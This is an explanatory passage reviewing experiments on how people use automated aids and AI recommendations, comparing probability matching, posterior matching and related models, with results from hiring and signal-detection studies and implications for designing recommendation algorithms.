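Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared matching with other ways of using advice. About 110 people in three experiments judged whether images of random blue and orange dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. In some blocks of trials, an automated aid gave its answer first. Participants were told that the aid was correct 93% of the time, and they learned after every trial whether they had been right.

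People were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% of the time with the aid (calculated from the published error rates). They would have been right about 93% of the time if they had ignored the images and copied the aid.

The matching model in this study assumes that people adopt the aid's answer with a probability of 93% and otherwise use their own judgement. Bartlett and McCarley compared how well this model and six others predicted sensitivity, which is people's ability to tell the two kinds of image apart. The aid improved sensitivity by 0.54. The table shows how far each model's prediction was from the observed sensitivity, with all three experiments combined.

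| How people might use the aid | Predicted minus observed sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Average both sets of evidence, with the best weights | +1.00 |
| Average both sets of evidence, with equal weights | +0.92 |
| Set the best cut-off after each answer from the aid | +0.69 |
| Answer "blue" only if both judge the image blue | +0.46 |
| Let whichever is more accurate decide | +0.29 |
| Match the aid's reliability | +0.11 |
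| Toss a coin when they disagree | −0.27 |

Matching came closest, but the result depends partly on the measure. For plain accuracy, matching predicts about 92% and coin tossing about 89% (again by calculation), so the observed 90% lies between them.

More seriously, matching failed to predict how people responded to the aid's answers. Someone who copies the aid 93% of the time, whatever the image looks like, will go along with it on about 94% of the trials where it is wrong. That requires an enormous shift in the person's cut-off between trials where the aid answers "blue" and trials where it answers "orange". People shifted their cut-offs towards the aid's answer, but only about a third as far as matching implies and half as far as would have been best (calculated from the published averages). Bartlett and McCarley conclude that participants probably did not match.

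They then fitted more flexible models to people's answers, and two did about equally well. In one, people move their cut-off in the right direction but not far enough, as they did when judging men's and women's heights in the experiment described earlier. In the other, each person has a fixed probability of accepting the aid's answer when they disagree with it. If people matched, these probabilities should have clustered around 93%, but the best fit spread them evenly from 0% to 100%. Bartlett and McCarley favour the first explanation because they find it unlikely that people would have no common tendency. A further test could check whether people reject the aid's answer more often when the image gives them strong evidence against it, which they would not do if their probability of accepting it were fixed.

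In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was. People could simply have followed the aid when the number was high and relied on their own judgement when it was low. But those who saw the numbers benefited no more from the aid than those who did not. Adding points for correct answers did not reliably help either. Bartlett and McCarley report in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* that changing how an aid displays its judgements did not change how much people depended on it.

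In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024), people with an aid again performed closest to the least efficient models. Designers can therefore use probability matching to roughly forecast how accurate people will be with an aid, as Bartlett and McCarley suggest, even if it misdescribes how people decide.

### Recommendations in the hiring game

The hiring game allows a more detailed test, because participants knew only an applicant's role and the algorithms used only the applicant's personality type. Besides the control group, McLaughlin and Spiess had four groups of about 240 people, and each group had a different algorithm. Participants could look up their algorithm's recommendation for each personality type, but they did not see the applicant's type.

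The Predictive algorithm recommends hiring a personality type if at least half of its applicants are good. This is the most accurate policy for an algorithm acting alone. The Complementary algorithm applies the same test but leaves out Engineering applicants, assuming that people will hire them anyway. Triage gives a recommendation only where it should improve on the decisions of a rational person who knows the role. Complementary Triage combines the two ideas.

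| Algorithm | Recommends rejecting | Recommends hiring | No recommendation | Correct decisions | Hiring rate | Decisions against the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | A | B, C, D, E | | 76.2% | 75.3% | 19.7% |
| Complementary | A, E | B, C, D | | 81.6% | 66.9% | 25.6% |
| Triage | A | D, E | B, C | 78.8% | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| Complementary Triage | A, E | D | B, C | 80.1% | 60.9% | 28.2% |

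All four groups did better than the control group, which was right 69.5% of the time. The Complementary algorithm produced the best result, although its lead over Complementary Triage was not statistically significant.

People followed each algorithm about as often as it was right, but they must have been selective about which recommendations they rejected. The Predictive algorithm's recommendations are right for 76% of applicants, and people followed them 80% of the time. The Complementary algorithm's are right for 72%, and people followed them 74% of the time. If people had chosen at random which recommendations to reject, they would have been right only about 66% of the time with the Predictive algorithm and 61% with the Complementary one. They were right 76% and 82% of the time, respectively.

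We can use the published averages to work out how selective participants' overrides were, because each override either corrects a wrong decision or makes a right one wrong. With the Complementary algorithm, participants overrode an average of 6.4 recommendations each and made 2.4 more correct decisions than if they had followed every recommendation, so about 4.4 of the overrides were right and 2.0 were wrong. With the Predictive algorithm, they overrode 4.9 and gained almost nothing, so only about half of those overrides were right.

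The Engineering applicants explain much of this difference. Participants knew that all of these applicants were good. The Complementary algorithm recommended rejecting four of them and the Predictive algorithm only two, so the Complementary algorithm made more errors that were easy to spot. McLaughlin and Spiess found that participants frequently and correctly overrode the recommendations for these applicants.

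### Testing posterior matching

A posterior matcher would combine the role with the recommendation before choosing. For example, the Predictive algorithm recommends hiring eight of the ten Sales applicants, and six of those eight are good. A posterior matcher hires each of the eight with a probability of 75% and is right about five of them on average. The two Sales applicants the algorithm recommends rejecting are certain to be bad, so the posterior matcher rejects both. This reference's predictions for posterior matching add up such cases for all the roles and algorithms.

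The table also shows a cruder rule, likewise calculated here, in which people hire 95% of Engineering applicants whatever the algorithm recommends. When they get a recommendation about a Sales or Communications applicant, they follow it two thirds of the time. Otherwise they hire at the control group's rates, about 60% for Sales and 24% for Communications.

| Algorithm | Correct: observed | Correct: posterior matching | Correct: crude rule | Hired: observed | Hired: posterior matching | Hired: crude rule |
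|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | 76.2% | 80% | 78% | 75.3% | 72% | 80% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 91% | 81% | 66.9% | 72% | 72% |
| Triage | 78.8% | 92% | 78% | 65.9% | 72% | 71% |
| Complementary Triage | 80.1% | 96% | 80% | 60.9% | 72% | 63% |

Posterior matching predicts neither the hiring rates nor the share of correct decisions accurately. A posterior matcher's hiring rate always equals the base rate, so the predicted rate is 72% in every group. The observed rates ranged from 61% to 75%, differing from 72% by four to fourteen standard errors. Posterior matching also overpredicts the share of correct decisions, by amounts ranging from about 4 percentage points with the Predictive algorithm to 16 with Complementary Triage.

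People may have misinterpreted the recommendations, or interpreted them correctly and then chosen poorly. Two of the algorithms, Triage and Complementary Triage, sometimes give no recommendation, and their results help to separate these explanations. With either one, the role and the recommendation (or its absence) together imply that an applicant is certainly good, certainly bad, or equally likely to be either. Matching and maximising are equally accurate in all three cases, so anyone who interpreted the recommendations correctly and followed either rule would be right 92% of the time with Triage and 96% with Complementary Triage. People's actual accuracy was 13 and 16 points lower, respectively. Careless errors like those the control group made with Engineering applicants would explain only a few points, so most of the shortfall probably came from not working out what the recommendations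 implied.

Participants probably found it hardest to infer what a missing recommendation meant. If one of these algorithms gives no recommendation, the applicant must be type B or C. Applicants of either type are certain to be good in Sales and bad in Communications. To use this, participants had to combine the list of recommendations with the picture of the applicant pool. The crude rule assumes that they treated a missing recommendation as no information, and it predicts their accuracy to within two points in every group. Its two-thirds figure was chosen to fit those accuracies, but not the hiring rates. The rule predicts the correct order of the hiring rates, but its predictions are all two to five points too high.

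Of the 961 participants who received recommendations, 376 answered at least one question about their own algorithm incorrectly, which is another sign of trouble with inference. These participants did no better with the three more elaborate algorithms than with the Predictive one, while those who answered every question correctly did better with the elaborate ones. People who read instructions carefully may also choose more carefully, so this comparison doesn't show that misunderstanding the algorithms caused the difference.

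The crude rule is consistent with probability matching in the decisions people made without using a recommendation. It also doesn't show whether each person followed two thirds of the recommendations or two thirds of the people followed all of them.

### Over-reliance as base-rate neglect

Mikhaylova and colleagues propose that people rely too much on AI because they neglect the base rate. Suppose 10% of applicants are good, and an AI recommends 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 applicants, it recommends 90 good ones and 90 bad ones, so a recommended applicant has a 50% chance of being good. Someone who assumes that half of all applicants are good would put the chance at 90%. So would someone who mistakes the share of good applicants the AI recommends for the share of recommended applicants who are good.

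A maximiser who made either mistake would hire everyone the AI recommended, and a matcher would hire 90% of them. The hiring game provides some evidence that people don't completely neglect base rates, because participants knew the base rate for each applicant's role and used it to override bad recommendations about engineers. But the engineers were an easy case because their base rate was 100%. People might still give too little weight to a base rate of 40% or 60% when a recommendation points the other way.

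Mikhaylova and colleagues suggest an interface that asks people to estimate the probability of an outcome before they see the AI's recommendation. It then shows how reliable the AI is, calculates the posterior probability, and lets people move a slider to see how their initial estimate affects the result. They have not yet tested it. If it worked, it would correct people's probability estimates, but someone who probability-matches could still reject an applicant with a 70% chance of being good.

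### Selection rates that follow a biased AI

People's choices can track the rate at which an AI favours a group even if nobody is trying to match it. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose three of five candidates to interview for a job. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two from one other racial group, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Simulated AI recommendations favoured White candidates at different rates. The table shows how often participants chose more White candidates than candidates from the other group.

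| AI recommendations | AI favours White candidates, high-status jobs | People favour them | AI favours White candidates, low-status jobs | People favour them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% | | 41% |
| Always favour the other group | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |
| Usually favour the other group | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Usually favour White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
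| Always favour White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |

In the middle rows, people's rates are statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. But each participant saw only four sets of candidates, one of them with a moderately biased AI. They couldn't tell from one set that the AI favours White candidates 74% of the time, so they had no such rate to match. More likely, most of them followed the recommendations they saw. If people follow an AI about three quarters of the time and otherwise favour each group equally often, they will favour its preferred group about 88% of the time (by calculation) when the AI always does, which is close to the average in the extreme rows.

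This experiment shows that people can pick up a bias from an AI even if they show little sign of it when working alone. Participants who considered the recommendations poor still moved towards them in some conditions. The experiment can't show how following the AI affected accuracy, because the four qualified candidates were meant to be equally suitable.

### Beliefs about an AI's track record

How much people rely on an AI depends on both its past successes and the fact that it is an AI. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025), 900 people looked at 24 records, each showing eight outcomes marked as successes or failures, and decided each time whether to count on the next outcome being a success. The researchers attributed the same records to an AI predicting share prices, a human predicting share prices, or rolls of a die that had to beat an unknown number.

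Half of the records contained mostly successes, about 71% on average, and the other half swapped the successes and failures, giving about 29%. Someone who matched the past success rate would count on a success about 42 percentage points more often after a mostly successful record than after a mostly unsuccessful one (calculated from the records). For someone who always went with the more common past outcome, the difference would be 100 points. The observed differences were 61 points for humans, 56 for AI and 30 for dice.

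People reacted to past success rates more strongly than probability matching predicts when they judged a human or an AI, and less strongly when they judged dice. The difference between humans and AI was not significant in a simple comparison, but it was in a statistical model that used every decision. People had no good reason to dismiss the dice records, because the number to beat stayed the same throughout each record. A rule based only on past success rates can't explain why identical records had such different effects.

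Herold and colleagues conclude that people treat AI as partly human. Another experiment, discussed in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), also found that people changed their beliefs by similar amounts whether advice was labelled as coming from a human or an AI.

When people can give a number instead of a yes-or-no answer, they often compromise. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people revised their forecasts after seeing advice, giving it a weight of 0.65 if it came from a company's AI and 0.55 if it came from a personal AI or a human expert. These estimates were too imprecise to show whether the sources really differed. The weights measure how far people moved toward the advice, not how often they adopted it. Someone who compromises in every forecast might also let advice shift their cut-off in a yes-or-no decision, as Bartlett and McCarley think their participants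 did.

### What this means for designing recommendations

Building the most accurate algorithm possible can be a mistake, because people may make better decisions with a less accurate one. In the hiring game, following every recommendation would produce 76% correct decisions with the Predictive algorithm and 72% with the Complementary algorithm. Real participants made 76% correct decisions with the Predictive algorithm and 82% with the Complementary algorithm. A more accurate algorithm would always help people who had no information of their own and followed its advice as often as it was right. If the algorithm were right with probability a, they would be right with probability a² + (1 − a)², which rises with a whenever a is above one half.

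*Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) found something similar with real biographies. Participants saw eight short biographies and picked the four people who had a particular occupation, such as surgeon. Some received recommendations from a neural network and others from a simpler model based on which words appeared in each biography. The table gives averages over six occupations, calculated from the published results.

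| Who chose | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| People alone | 58% |
| Neural network alone | 85% |
| People with the neural network | 66% |
| Simpler model alone | 83% |
| People with the simpler model | 72% |

People gained more from the simpler model than from the neural network, although it was slightly less accurate and the display was identical. These averages are what we'd expect if people adopted the neural network's answer 30% of the time and the simpler model's 55% of the time, and otherwise used their own judgement. Both rates are far from the models' accuracy. Participants had not been told how accurate the models were, so they could not have deliberately matched their reliance to it.

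A designer therefore needs to know where people make mistakes without help and which recommendations they will accept. McLaughlin and Spiess derive a rule for using this information when designers have records of people's unaided decisions and know which applicants were good. In the hiring game, both kinds of mistake count equally. If people are no more likely to accept a recommendation when it would correct them than when it would mislead them, the algorithm should recommend against a decision about a given type of applicant only when people who make that decision are wrong at least half the time. If neither hiring nor rejecting meets that test, the algorithm should make no recommendation.

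The recommendation for type E applicants depends on that assumption. In the control group, 53% of decisions to reject them were wrong, compared with 36% of decisions to hire them, so the rule recommends hiring. But two of the five are engineers, whom participants will usually hire anyway, and two are bad Sales applicants, whom participants could be persuaded to reject. If people are at least about four times as likely to accept a recommendation when it would correct a mistake (calculated from the published rule and error rates), the rule recommends rejection instead. The designer can't determine which recommendation is better from the data on unaided decisions, because those data are the same in both cases.

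Whether an AI should stay silent depends on how people choose without a recommendation. A maximiser who correctly interpreted the silence about types B and C would hire the engineers and Sales applicants, reject the Communications applicants, and make no mistakes. For a maximiser, silence is clearly better than a recommendation to hire everyone, which would be right only 80% of the time if people followed it. But the control group was right about only 77% of these applicants, because it turned away so many good Sales applicants. If people ignore what they could infer from silence and choose as the control group did, silence is no better than a recommendation that they follow.

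Designers also can't assume that people will respond to a recommendation the same way regardless of the rest of the algorithm. For each personality type, McLaughlin and Spiess picked the recommendation from whichever group had been most accurate on that type, and the result was identical to the Triage algorithm. If people's responses didn't depend on the algorithm as a whole, the Triage group should have done at least as well as any other, apart from chance. Instead, it was almost three points less accurate than the Complementary group, a gap of more than two and a half standard errors (by calculation). An algorithm that always gave a recommendation may have been easier for participants to understand.

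Withholding advice may still have other benefits. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2023 study by Noti and Chen in which withholding some advice made people rely more on the rest. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) argues that advice must be accurate and convincing to be worth giving, and notes that people's willingness to accept it depends on how confident the AI appears and how confident they are.

Designers can also avoid depending on people to accept advice by not showing it to them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that accuracy improves when a system collects the human's and the AI's judgements independently and then combines them. People then can't reject good advice at random, but they also can't correct the AI's obvious errors the way participants in the hiring game did with engineers. The combining rule would have to identify when to rely on the person instead.
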